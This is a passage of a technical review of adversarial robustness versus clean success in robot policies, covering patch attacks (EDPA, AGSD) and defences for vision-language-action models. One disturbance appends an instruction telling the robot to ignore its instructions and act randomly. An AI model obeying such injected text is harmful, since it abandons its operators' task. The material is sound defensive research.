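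Several methods try to make robust policies less cautious. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, offer a softer objective alongside the strict worst-case one and describe it as less conservative. In their main result, both kinds of policy beat non-robust ones in perturbed versions of nine MuJoCo tasks, but this does not show what happens to clean return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adjusts the adversary's strength during training to ease the trade-off between robustness and average performance in the original environment.

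Clean task success can fall because adversarial training itself fails, as well as because the policy becomes cautious. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that RARL can be unstable and fail to converge even in simple linear systems with quadratic costs. A policy from training that has not converged may be slow and still unsafe.

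### Mobile robots steered off course

Lee and colleagues report clean results as the number of goals reached, which is closer to task success than return is. In two simulated tasks, a mobile robot travels to a goal, and a new goal appears each time it arrives. The adversary perturbs the motor commands to steer the robot to a different place. It worked best when it received only the robot's commands and the robot's distance from that place, without the robot's sensor readings.

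Training the policy and the adversary together from scratch failed, and so did training a new policy against an already trained adversary. Only fine-tuning a competent policy against an already trained adversary produced robustness, and the paper reports that this worked in only three of five runs. The table shows goals reached per 1,000-step episode.

| Minimum distance between the two goals | Under attack, before → after | No attack, before → after | Change with no attack |
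|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 → 5.72 | 11.5 → 9.44 | −18% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 → 5.48 | 11.3 → 9.18 | −19% |
| 1.5 | 0.66 → 5.38 | 10.9 → 8.88 | −19% |

When undisturbed, the robots reached nearly a fifth fewer goals after fine-tuning, a result Lee and colleagues call "slightly lower". The three rows test the same policies, so they are not independent evidence of a drop. In the first row, the standard deviation rises from 1.97 to 3.21 after fine-tuning. The drop of 2.06 goals is well outside sampling error if the averages cover ten episodes for each of five policies, as in the main experiments, and all 50 episodes are independent. But it could be chance if most of the variation is between the five policies. For the fine-tuned policies, the main text graphs only rewards under attack, and the undisturbed goal counts are in the supplement.

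The successful policies issued maximum or minimum commands much more often, as expected for an action adversary based on the reaching task. On a physical robot, these extreme commands would wear out parts, and the number of goals reached does not measure that wear.

### Can the best ordinary policy also be the most robust?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness need not cost any clean return. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. They assume that no allowed perturbation changes the best action:

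$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s',a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every } s' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of it}.$$

If the adversary only swaps states that share an optimal action, the optimal policy loses nothing under attack, because the action it picks for the false state is also right for the true one. The three-state example from 2020 violates this assumption because its adversary swaps states that need different actions.

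Taken literally, the assumption that a change in state smaller than $\varepsilon$ never changes the best action almost never holds for a walking robot. If the possible states form one connected region, a chain of steps shorter than $\varepsilon$ links any two of them. If none of these steps changed the best action, the same action would be best in every state, but a walking robot has to bend its leg in some states and straighten it in others.

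Li and colleagues reply that exceptions are rare because, apart from a negligible set, they occur only near states where two actions tie. They estimate the volume of exceptional states at about $\varepsilon^d$ for $d$ state variables. But two actions normally tie along a surface, and the layer within $\varepsilon$ of a surface has a volume proportional to $\varepsilon$. The two estimates differ greatly for Hopper, which has 11 variables and a budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.075, because $\varepsilon^{11}$ is about $4\times10^{-13}$. Volume is also a poor guide to how often the robot reaches these states, because a walking robot crosses the boundary between bending and straightening at every stride.

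A longer version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead restricts the adversary to perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. It extends the training method to PPO and tests it on MuJoCo tasks, but the theory still assumes a finite set of actions, whereas motor torques are continuous and the best torque usually shifts slightly with any change of state. An approximate version of the claim may still hold where a slightly wrong torque barely reduces reward.

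The theorem describes an ideal policy, and the 2024 paper also explains why trained networks fall short of it. Standard Q-learning, which learns an estimate of $Q^*$ and picks the highest-valued action, keeps the average error of that estimate small. A small average error permits narrow spikes of large error, and in one constructed example almost every state has a spike within the adversary's reach. Clean return stays high because the robot seldom lands on a spike. Minimizing the largest error removes the spikes, leaving the policy vulnerable only near states where the best action actually changes. The largest error over a continuous state space is impossible to compute during training, so both papers minimize a substitute. They report better performance both with and without attacks.

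## Clean success after hardening only the visual encoder

Hardening only the visual encoder of a VLA model takes less computation than training all the model's weights on attacked images. Xu and colleagues did this for OpenVLA and left its language model, which produces the actions, unchanged. Their attack, EDPA, optimizes a visible patch to push the encoder's features away from their clean values and disrupt the match between those features and the instruction.

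### Matching the original encoder's features

Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the copy being tuned, $v$ a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ the same image with the patch $\delta$ on it. Tuning solves

$$\min_E\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha_2\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|_2^2+(1-\alpha_2)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|_2^2\Big],\qquad \alpha_2=0.5 .$$

Both terms have the same target, the original encoder's features for the clean image. The first term keeps the encoder's features on clean images close to the original ones, and the second trains it to ignore the patch. If both terms reached zero, the frozen layers would receive the same features they were trained on, and clean success would not change.

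The target has to come from the original encoder. If the loss only compared the tuned encoder's own features on clean and patched images, the encoder could minimize it by producing the same features for every scene.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) had already applied this idea to CLIP, an image encoder that many vision-language models share, in *Robust CLIP*. They minimize the largest feature error that any small pixel perturbation can cause, again measured from the original clean features. Their loss needs no separate clean term, because the worst error within the perturbation budget is at least as large as the clean error. Xu and colleagues do need one, because their patched images always contain a patch, and a low error on those images does not guarantee a low error on clean ones.

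Schlarmann and colleagues tuned a CLIP encoder with the anchor and put it into LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them, without retraining LLaVA. LLaVA's average clean score on four tasks fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with a tuning budget of 2/255, and to 65.0 with 4/255. An earlier method, which tuned the encoder to classify attacked images correctly and had no anchor, lowered the score to 61.6 and 55.2 at the same budgets. Anchoring avoided about two thirds of that loss at the smaller budget and about half at the larger one.

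### Why a small feature error can still spoil an action

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small error in an image's features has a limited effect on how well the image matches a text. If the error is 5% of the length of the original feature vector, the cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 0.1. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the most similar text, so its answer can change only if its two highest similarities were within 0.2 of each other.

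The theorem does not cover the robot's actions, which many frozen layers compute from the features. Suppose these layers close the gripper when a weighted sum of the features, $w\cdot z$, passes a threshold. A feature error $e$ changes the sum by $w\cdot e$, which equals $\|w\|\,\|e\|$ if $e$ points along $w$. An error of the same length in a random direction typically changes the sum by only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much, where $d$ is the number of features, or 1/64 as much for 4,096 features. The anchoring loss depends only on the length of $e$, so it is the same for both errors, and the frozen layers cannot adjust to either.

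The details that matter for control may also make up only a small part of the features, so an average over all features would give them little weight. In early tests reported in *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, policies succeeded in 80.0% of attempts when robot training included the encoder and in 46.7% when the encoder stayed frozen. The tests were small, but they suggest that the action layers rely on visual details the encoder learns during robot training.

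### What the tuning cost and gained in each suite

Xu and colleagues ran 1,500 episodes per suite and condition. Besides EDPA, they used two older patch attacks, UADA and UPA, which target OpenVLA's actions directly. All three attacks caused the original model to fail in at least 92% of episodes on every suite.

| Suite | Clean failure, before → after | Change in points | EDPA failure, before → after | Highest failure under the three attacks, after |
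|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% → 17.9% | +3.8 | 100% → 39.4% | 65.4% |
| Object | 12.0% → 17.3% | +5.3 | 100% → 58.6% | 58.8% |
| Goal | 26.9% → 22.8% | −4.1 | 100% → 73.9% | 91.6% |
| Long | 48.1% → 49.0% | +0.9 | 100% → 91.2% | 97.4% |

The paper reports a mean rise in clean failure of 1.6 points, but its table gives about 1.5. Both figures average over large differences between suites. Excluding the Goal suite, the mean rise is 3.3 points. The change on every suite except Long is larger than sampling error.

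The improvement on Goal may reflect a weak baseline. *OpenVLA* gives a failure rate of 20.8% on Goal, also from 1,500 episodes, compared with Xu and colleagues' 26.9%. With 20.8% as the baseline, the tuned encoder would have raised the failure rate on Goal by 2.0 points, and the mean increase over the four suites would have been 3.0 points.

However, Xu and colleagues' baseline of 73.1% on Goal is close to the clean success rates that *StableVLA* (2026) and *VeriSpace* (2026) list for OpenVLA, 74.0% and 74.4%. On Object, those two papers list only 69.6% and 65.2%, whereas *OpenVLA* lists 88.4%, so the set-ups or the models evidently differ. If small differences in image processing lower the original model's success, an encoder that has learned to ignore patches may tolerate those differences better. The gain on Goal would then be real, but it would disappear in a set-up that matched the training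 images more closely.

A badly placed patch may also do more harm during tuning in some suites than in others. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a patch sometimes covers an important object, which could damage the encoder. The loss then trains the encoder to produce features of an object that the image does not show. In the Goal suite, the objects and their layout stay the same from task to task, so the encoder can infer what the patch hides. The layout changes in Spatial and the objects change in Object, so the encoder cannot reliably do so. Clean success fell most on those two suites, as this explanation predicts, but nobody has tested it by keeping patches off the objects.

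Spatial and Object also gained the most robustness. Success under EDPA rose from zero to 60.6% on Spatial and 41.4% on Object, compared with 26.1% on Goal and 8.8% on Long. Goal and Long lost little clean success but did not gain strong protection. Four suites are too few to establish a trend.

Whether tuning the encoder raises overall success depends on how often the robot meets a patch. If tuning lowers success by $c$ points on clean attempts and raises it by $g$ points on attacked ones, overall success rises only when more than $c/(c+g)$ of attempts are attacked. For EDPA patches, this break-even share is 6% on Spatial, 11% on Object and 9% on Long.

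Tuning nearly eliminated the harm from patches of random noise. Before tuning, these patches raised the failure rate on Spatial from 14.1% to 34.8%. Afterward, the failure rate with a noise patch was within 1.5 points of the clean rate on every suite. This may be the more useful result for a robot that is more likely to encounter a stray sticker than an attacker.

### Adding one task's defence to another task's policy

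Tuning the encoder again for every new task repeats much of the work. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested whether the result from one task could be reused in a policy for another. For a source task $i$, they subtract the encoder's original weights from its hardened weights to get an update $\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{robust}}-\theta_i$, then add this update to the encoder of a policy for a different task. The two encoders need the same architecture and starting weights, but the target policy needs no adversarial training of its own.

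Their main experiments use OpenVLA-OFT, which has a main camera and a wrist camera, and each figure comes from 500 episodes. Xu and colleagues' method, applied directly to the target suite, lowered clean success by 0.8 points on Goal and 0.6 on Long. A single update taken from Spatial or Object lowered it by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

Borrowing is riskier because the anchor keeps only the Spatial encoder's clean features close to their original values during tuning on Spatial. The same weight change can affect an encoder specialized for Goal differently, and no part of the loss constrains that encoder's features.

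Combining the Spatial and Object updates reduced the cost. The two updates are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity $c$ of 0.094, so their average is much shorter than either one. For two updates of equal length $r$,

$$\|\bar\Delta\|=r\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}=10.60\times\sqrt{\frac{1.094}{2}}\approx 7.84 ,$$

which agrees with the measured length. Zhang, Yang and colleagues multiply the average by $10.60/7.84\approx1.352$ to restore the typical length of a single update. They call the result SN-TRV. In effect, the target encoder receives 68% of each source update. This combination cost nothing measurable on Goal and 0.8 points on Long.

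Clean success depends heavily on the length of the update. Adding both updates in full, which doubles the average, lowered clean success from 97.2% to 86.4% on Goal and from 93.2% to 76.8% on Long. The plain average, which is shorter than the rescaled one, also did slightly worse, by 2.6 points on Goal and 2.8 on Long. That difference is barely larger than sampling error on Goal and well within it on Long, so it is only weak evidence that the longer update preserves clean success better.

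The low costs on OpenVLA-OFT did not carry over to the other two models.

| Model and suite | Original clean success | Drop after tuning on the target suite | Drop with the Spatial update | Drop with the rescaled combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% | 2.0 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
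| π0, Goal | 93.8% | 1.6 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| π0, Long | 81.0% | 2.4 | 10.0 | 5.2 |

Clean success fell by an average of 1.7 points with direct tuning, 2.2 with the rescaled combination and 6.6 with the Spatial update. For π0, direct tuning means one encoder tuned on all four suites together. The OpenVLA row for Goal shows a drop where Xu and colleagues reported a gain, but it is not a replication of their experiment. Both papers report 77.2% clean success after tuning and differ only in the original model's score.

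### Attacks that the tuning did not anticipate

In the main tests, Zhang, Yang and colleagues used patches optimized against the undefended policy. An attacker with a copy of the hardened encoder can make more effective patches, so the researchers also ran an adaptive attack, in which they optimized new EDPA patches against each defended policy for the same 50,000 steps.

On Long, the success rate of directly tuned OpenVLA-OFT fell from 85.2% under the old patches to 43.8% under the new ones. The undefended policy succeeded in 10.0% of episodes, so more than half of the apparent gain over it disappeared. On Goal, the success rate fell only from 96.2% to 85.4%. The rescaled combination lost a similar amount, ending at 46.6% on Long and 81.2% on Goal. These figures may still be too high, because the researchers optimized the patches for the two cameras separately, and an attacker who optimized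 them together might find a stronger pair.

The tuning procedure partly explains this weakness. It updates the patch once per training step and restarts it from random colours every 1,000 steps, so the encoder never trains on a patch with more than 1,000 updates, although an attacker can use 50,000.

Published results for the same defence also differ. Xu and colleagues found that their tuned OpenVLA succeeded in 26.1% of Goal episodes under EDPA, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues reported 60.4%. The gap could arise if the two groups optimized their patches against different versions of the policy.

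AGSD, a different kind of attack from the same laboratory as SN-TRV, removes almost all of the protection. It optimizes a patch to attract the attention of the tokens that determine the robot's action. Under AGSD, OpenVLA with Xu and colleagues' defence succeeded in 2.8% of episodes on Goal and 1.0% on Long. With the borrowed version of the defence, it succeeded in 2.0% and 0.8%.

Attention is vulnerable because a few image tokens can dominate it. Suppose an image has 256 tokens that receive equal attention, and a patch covers 13 of them, about 5%. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the tokens' scores, so raising the 13 scores by 3 multiplies their weights relative to the other tokens by about 20 and gives them 52% of the total. The features of the other 243 tokens may hardly change, so a loss that averages feature errors over the whole image can be small even while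 the policy attends mostly to the patch.

Against EDPA, the defence was worthwhile on Object if more than 11% of attempts included a patch. Against AGSD, it raised success on Object by only 0.2 points, so the break-even share rises to 96%. On Spatial, where the gain against AGSD was 9.8 points, the share rises from 6% to 28%. The drop in clean success is the same whichever attack the robot meets, so a drop of a few points can outweigh the benefit if the defence protects against only one kind of patch.

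### Constraining attention as well as features

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, introduced AGSD together with a defence called SARF. It also tunes only the encoder, but its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SARF}}=0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}}+1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{geometry}} .$$

The feature term keeps each image token's features pointing in the same direction as the original encoder's clean features. The attention term compares the action tokens' attention over the patched image with the original policy's attention over the clean one. The geometry term preserves the similarities between image tokens, with more weight on the regions mentioned in the instruction.

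Zhang, Yin and colleagues removed the terms one at a time on Spatial, where the untuned model failed in 14.2% of clean episodes and in every episode under AGSD.

| Loss | Clean failure | Failure under AGSD |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 14.4% | 17.0% |
| Without the feature term | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Without the attention term | 14.2% | 87.5% |
| Without the geometry term | 14.0% | 35.8% |

The feature term provides nearly all of the protection for clean success. Removing it more than doubled clean failures, even though the other two terms also refer to the original policy. The attention term provides most of the resistance to AGSD. Without it, SARF failed under AGSD about as often as Xu and colleagues' defence, which failed in 90.2% of Spatial episodes.

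Across the four suites, SARF raised mean clean failure from 23.2% to 23.5%, with rises of 0.2 points on three suites and 0.4 on the other. A closely related defence in *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) raised clean failure by 0.1 points on every suite, or one or two extra failures in 1,500 episodes. Two independent runs of the same policy would usually differ by more than that. The results are plausible if the tuned policy acts almost identically to the original from the same starting states, but such small differences are not a precise estimate of how much hardening reduces clean success.

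When Zhang, Yin and colleagues optimized new AGSD patches against SARF, mean failure was 28.6%, compared with 96.6% for Xu and colleagues' defence. This is a large improvement, but the adaptive attack has the same objective that SARF was designed to resist. Xu and colleagues' defence also looked much stronger against its own attack than against the next one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues leave adaptive attacks by other groups to future work, and the later comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues comes from the same laboratory.

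Yin and Zhang also warn that tying features to the original encoder might hurt the policy in new environments or with unusual objects. The features are tied only on images like those used in tuning, and the LIBERO scores come from the same tasks.

How much these defences reduce clean success on physical robots is still unknown. The laboratory ran hundreds of trials on a PiPER arm for each of its three papers, but it reports clean success only for the undefended policies. The SARF trials do give a rough upper limit on the loss. The original policy succeeded in 72% of clean attempts, and the SARF policy succeeded in 65% of attempts with an attacking patch in view. Unless the patch helped the robot, SARF's clean success should be at least about 65%, a drop of no more than about 7 points, ignoring sampling error. For Xu and colleagues' defence, the trials by Zhang, Yang and colleagues give a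 limit of 19.5 points, which is too loose to show whether the drop is as small on a real arm as it is in simulation.

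## Clean success after training the whole manipulation policy

Unlike encoder tuning, Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA also trains the layers that produce actions. On π0, it updates every weight of the 300-million-parameter network that generates actions. It tunes the vision-language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to each large weight matrix and leaves the matrix itself fixed. *RobustVLA: Robustness-Aware Reinforcement Post-Training* (2025) describes a separate method with the same name, which trains VLA models with reinforcement learning, smoothness penalties and adjustable noise.

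### Worst-case noise on the demonstrated actions

π0 generates actions by flow matching. It starts from a random sequence $z$ and moves it in small steps towards an action sequence, in directions that a network predicts from the images and instruction. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated sequence $A$ with noise, $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)z$, for a random $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the difference $u=z-A$ by minimizing $\|v_\theta(A^\tau,o)-u\|^2$, where $o$ is the observation.

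RobustVLA adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the demonstrated actions. This shifts the mixed sequence by $\tau\delta$ and the target by $-\delta$, so the adversary solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.03}\;\big\|v_\theta(A^\tau+\tau\delta,\,o)-u+\delta\big\|^2 .$$

Guo and colleagues search for $\delta$ with three PGD steps of 0.01 and limit it to 1.5% of each action's range. A disturbance of this size is hard for π0 to handle. Noise of 0.05 during execution cut its success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 0.1 made it fail completely.

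An image perturbation changes the input and keeps the target, but this one changes the target, which makes it less of a threat to clean success. Suppose the small shift in the network's input has little effect, and let $r=v_\theta-u$ be the clean error. The adversary then gives each $\delta_i$ the sign of $r_i$, and the loss becomes

$$\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

This is smallest at $r=0$ for every budget, so training does not favor lower accuracy in a network that can fit the demonstrations exactly. In the reaching task, by contrast, the perfect policy did worse on the training objective than a cautious one when the observation budget was large enough.

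Disagreement among demonstrators changes the result only slightly. Suppose that in the same state 70% of demonstrators move by 0 and 30% move by 1. A policy with standard training predicts the average, 0.3. Adding the worst-case loss to the clean loss with equal weight moves the best prediction to $0.3-0.2\varepsilon$, which is 0.294 when the budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.03.

Guo and colleagues also describe the action term as a penalty on outliers. The slope of $(|r|+\varepsilon)^2$ is $2(|r|+\varepsilon)$, so under the same simplification the adversary increases the slope by $2\varepsilon$ for every error, whatever its size. Compared with ordinary squared error, this gives small errors more relative weight and outliers less.

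### A bandit that chooses the input perturbation

Rotating the camera image or rewording the instruction should not change the correct action, so for input perturbations RobustVLA keeps the demonstrated target. It uses one type of perturbation per training step and treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. The upper confidence bound rule picks the type $i$ with the largest value of

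$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $r_i$ is the normalized increase in loss that type $i$ causes, $n$ is the number of steps so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the program has chosen that type. The square root keeps rarely used types in play. With $\alpha=1$, after 1,000 steps it is 0.83 for a type used 10 times and 0.12 for one used 500 times. The program then adds a PGD perturbation to the pixels, within the usual 8/255.

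The published pseudocode updates the bandit with the negative of the loss, which would favour the mildest perturbation. This contradicts the text's definition of the reward and may be only a sign error in the listing.

The total loss adds the action and input terms to the clean loss. Guo and colleagues call this a TRADES objective, but its robust terms compare the perturbed prediction with the demonstration, whereas TRADES compares it with the network's own clean prediction. The objective is closer to training on a mix of clean and adversarial examples.

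### What each part of RobustVLA costs

Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately on LIBERO. None of their 17 test perturbations comes from an attack optimized against the trained policy.

| Training of π0 | Clean success | Mean success over 17 perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 62.6% |
| Worst-case action noise only | 96.0% | 64.8% |
| Input perturbations only | 94.9% | 71.7% |
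| Both, without the bandit | 94.9% | 69.3% |
| Full RobustVLA | 95.5% | 76.6% |
| Random augmentation | 94.8% | 61.8% |

The action term did not measurably reduce clean success, as the calculation above predicts. The four versions trained on perturbed inputs averaged 95.0%, one percentage point below the two versions trained without them. If every figure comes from 2,000 independent episodes, the sampling margin on that difference is about ±0.8 points, so the loss would be just detectable.

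However, clean success across the four bandit settings has a standard deviation of 1.0 point, about twice what sampling 2,000 episodes would produce. If this spread is ordinary variation between runs and not an effect of the settings, the margin of error grows to about ±1.7 points on the one-point difference and about ±2.8 points on the half-point gap between full RobustVLA and standard training. Training on perturbed inputs may therefore lower clean success by about a point, but these experiments are not enough to establish that.

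Increasing the action budget gives clearer evidence that adversarial training lowers clean success. With budgets of 0.015, 0.03 and 0.06, clean success was 95.8%, 95.5% and 93.9%. Mean success under the five action perturbations was 51.8%, 53.3% and 53.2%, compared with 44.5% for standard π0. Doubling the budget from 0.03 to 0.06 lowered clean success by 1.6 points without improving robustness. The drop is slightly larger than the sampling margin of ±1.4 points, though smaller than the spread between bandit settings. The simplified formula does not predict a loss of this size, so the shift in the network's input may matter more at larger budgets.

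The 14-point mean gain in robustness is uneven across perturbations. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels and from 51.4% to 93.8% with Gaussian pixel noise. These two perturbations account for almost half of the total gain. Success under an external push rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. A robot that never encounters dead pixels or heavy camera noise would gain much less than 14 points to offset any loss in clean success.

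Random augmentation raised success with dead pixels by 33.7 points but lowered it by 22.5 points with distracting instructions, and average success fell slightly.

Guo and colleagues also trained OpenVLA with RobustVLA, which raised its mean success over the 17 perturbations from 34.4% to 47.6%. They don't report the trained model's success on clean images, but it succeeded in 80.9% of episodes with motion blur, while Xu and colleagues measured an average of 74.7% for the original OpenVLA on clean images. Unless blur helps the robot, clean success was probably at least as high after RobustVLA training as before. The additional training could explain a rise, since OpenVLA had more room to improve than π0.

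### Perturbed training followed by clean training

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, train on disturbed and clean data in separate stages. The first stage runs for 50,000 steps, on disturbed instructions and then disturbed images. The second runs for 8,000 steps on clean demonstrations only, at a tenth of the learning rate. The clean stage can therefore move the weights only about a sixtieth as far as the first.

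The first stage of STRONG-VLA follows a curriculum that raises the maximum severity of disturbances in three phases and disturbs a growing share of the examples. Severity ranges from 0 to 1 and is, depending on the disturbance, the share of text corrupted, the relative change in pixel values, the share of the image hidden, or the rotation or shift relative to its maximum. STRONG-VLA draws the disturbances at random within these limits, so it is random augmentation with a schedule, not adversarial training.

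| Model | Clean success, before → after | Change in points | Sampling margin with 400 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.25% → 69.25% | −1.00 | ±6.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.50% → 95.75% | −0.75 | ±2.7 |
| π0 | 89.75% → 92.50% | +2.75 | ±3.9 |

Xie and colleagues do not state the number of episodes, but their success rates come in steps of 0.25 points, which suggests 400 per condition. The three changes would then be four more failures, three more failures and eleven fewer failures, all too small to distinguish from chance. The tuned OpenVLA scored 74.50% with Gaussian noise that varied from frame to frame, five points above its clean result, which suggests how much these figures fluctuate.

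The gain for π0 may also reflect a weak baseline. Guo and colleagues measured 96.0% for standard π0, which is higher than the model scored here even after STRONG-VLA training. Xie and colleagues compare each tuned model with the original but include no control trained for 58,000 further steps on clean demonstrations. Such a control might have improved as much or more.

Most of the added robustness is to disturbed instructions. One disturbance appends a sentence telling the robot to ignore its instructions and act randomly. With this sentence added, the original OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 1.75% of episodes and the tuned one in 72.25%. On OpenVLA, among the kinds of disturbance used in training, mean success rose by 21.0 points for text but only 4.2 points for images. The small changes in clean success are therefore little guide to how much clean success would be lost in exchange for a large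 gain in visual robustness.

With stronger Gaussian noise, OpenVLA succeeded in only 1.0% of episodes after STRONG-VLA training, compared with 60.9% after RobustVLA training. Xie and colleagues' baseline figures in this comparison match those in Guo and colleagues' earlier paper to the decimal and appear to come from it, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

Xie and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on a physical AIRBOT Play arm, with ten clean trials per task and model. After adversarial training, success at placing a cube on a plate fell from 8 in 10 to 6 in 10, while success at placing a carrot in a bowl stayed at 10 in 10. If two equally good policies had 14 successes between them in 20 cube trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 63% of the time. The trials do show that robustness improved, as successes across the five disturbances and both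 tasks rose from 31 in 100 to 66 in 100.

### Do clean and perturbed examples conflict?

Xie and colleagues justify the two stages by arguing that training on clean and disturbed inputs at once produces conflicting gradients. The policy must respond to fine detail in clean inputs, they say, but ignore misleading detail in disturbed ones. Their measurements on OpenVLA allow a test of this claim.

Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss and $g_p$ the gradient of the perturbed loss. A training step of size $\eta$ that uses only perturbed examples changes the clean loss by approximately

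$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\approx-\eta\,\|g_c\|\,\|g_p\|\cos(g_c,g_p)+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g_p^{\top}Hg_p ,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the clean loss. If the cosine is positive, a small enough step lowers both losses. The two objectives oppose each other only if it is negative.

| OpenVLA | Cosine, clean and text-perturbed | Cosine, clean and image-perturbed | Clean loss | Loss with text and image both perturbed |
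|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.092 | 0.511 | 0.257 | 3.234 |
| Joint training on a mixture | 0.495 | 0.659 | 0.155 | 0.206 |
| Perturbed stage only | 0.465 | 0.586 | 0.271 | 0.412 |
| Both stages (STRONG-VLA) | 0.409 | 0.544 | 0.013 | 0.085 |

Every cosine is positive. The lowest, 0.092, is an angle of about 85 degrees, so clean and text-perturbed examples are weakly aligned in the original model. This is still more alignment than chance would produce, since two random directions among a million weights would have a cosine of only about 0.001. For images, the alignment is substantial from the start.

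When alignment is weak, large steps can still raise the clean loss. By the formula above, the largest step that does not raise it is proportional to the cosine, so, other things being equal, that step is about 5.6 times smaller for text disturbances than for image disturbances. The original model also has a very high perturbed loss, which probably produces large gradients. This could explain why the perturbed stage raised the clean loss slightly, from 0.257 to 0.271. A lower learning rate might have prevented that without a separate clean stage.

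The losses are also evidence against a lasting conflict between the clean and perturbed objectives. Joint training lowered both losses together. The clean stage of STRONG-VLA used no perturbed examples, yet it cut the perturbed loss by 79%, from 0.412 to 0.085. If the objectives were opposed, this stage would have raised the perturbed loss. Joint training also produced the best alignment (the highest cosines in the table), but Xie and colleagues do not consider it the best method.

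The lower learning rate may account for much of the benefit that Xie and colleagues attribute to separating the stages. Loss often falls when the learning rate drops near the end of training. A fair test would end joint training with 8,000 steps on the same mixture at the reduced rate. Average cosines could also hide conflicts on individual examples or in individual layers, which Xie and colleagues did not measure.

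### Joint training against staged training

For manipulation policies, a low clean loss is poor evidence of clean success. STRONG-VLA reduced OpenVLA's clean loss to a twentieth of its original value, but clean success fell from 70.25% to 69.25%. Similarly, in Cowling's robot trials, policies with nearly equal action errors had very different success rates.

Xie and colleagues state that joint training reduces clean performance, but they report no clean success rate for joint training or for the perturbed stage alone. The closest substitute for those rates is their test with image noise that changes from frame to frame. Three of the four noise types left the original OpenVLA at about 73% success, close to its clean rate, and the fourth lowered it to 56%.

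| OpenVLA training | Mean success with frame-by-frame image noise |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.56% |
| Joint training | 67.44% |
| Perturbed stage only | 64.81% |
| Both stages, without the curriculum | 64.44% |
| Both stages, with the curriculum | 68.63% |

With 1,600 episodes per row, the sampling margin on a difference is about ±3.3 points. The perturbed stage alone lost 3.8 points, just outside that margin, and the full method recovered that loss. Joint training lost 1.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from no loss or from the full method's result. The margins should be somewhat wider, because the four noise types probably share the same scenes.

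The version without the curriculum includes the clean stage, yet it scored no higher than the perturbed stage alone, which is a problem for the staged explanation. If 8,000 clean steps reliably restored the policy, this version should have recovered too. Its low score may be due to chance, or the clean stage may work only after gradual exposure to disturbances.

Joint training also achieved most of STRONG-VLA's gain in robustness. For the text disturbances used in training, it raised mean success from 47.14% to 65.57%, while STRONG-VLA reached 68.14%. For image disturbances, joint training reached 51.13% and STRONG-VLA 51.25%. These results do not show that joint training sacrifices clean success for robustness, though staged training may still be better.

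### A filter in place of adversarial training

*StableVLA* instead changes the adapter, the small network that passes image features from the visual encoder to the language model. Its training images are altered only by the mild cropping and colour changes common in robot training. The new adapter measures how strongly feature channels vary together across the image. Channels that carry information about objects tend to be correlated, while random sensor noise tends not to be, so a learned gate can suppress the noise.

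Let $X$ contain the features, with one row per image location and one column per channel. For each group of channels, the adapter computes

$$G=(XW)^{\top}X,\qquad Z=V\,\sigma(tG),$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $V$ is a transformed copy of the features, $t$ is a learned scale and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each entry into a gate between 0 and 1. Filtering can also remove detail that a gripper needs. The final design therefore adds the filtered features to the output of an ordinary adapter, which keeps the fine spatial information.

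Clean success averaged 96.15% with the ordinary adapter and 96.65% with the combined one across the four LIBERO suites. With 500 episodes per suite, the sampling margin on that half-point gain is about ±1.2 points. Mean success under severe image corruptions rose from 58.5% to 79.1%. For different tasks, the designers adjusted how often training switches off the ordinary path, which may inflate both results.

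With filtering alone and no path for fine detail, the robot completed an average of 1.64 clean tasks per chain on CALVIN, a benchmark in which it attempts chains of five tasks. The average was 4.17 with the combined design and 4.14 with the ordinary adapter. On LIBERO, filtering alone lowered clean success by only 0.3 points, so testing only on LIBERO would not have revealed this loss.

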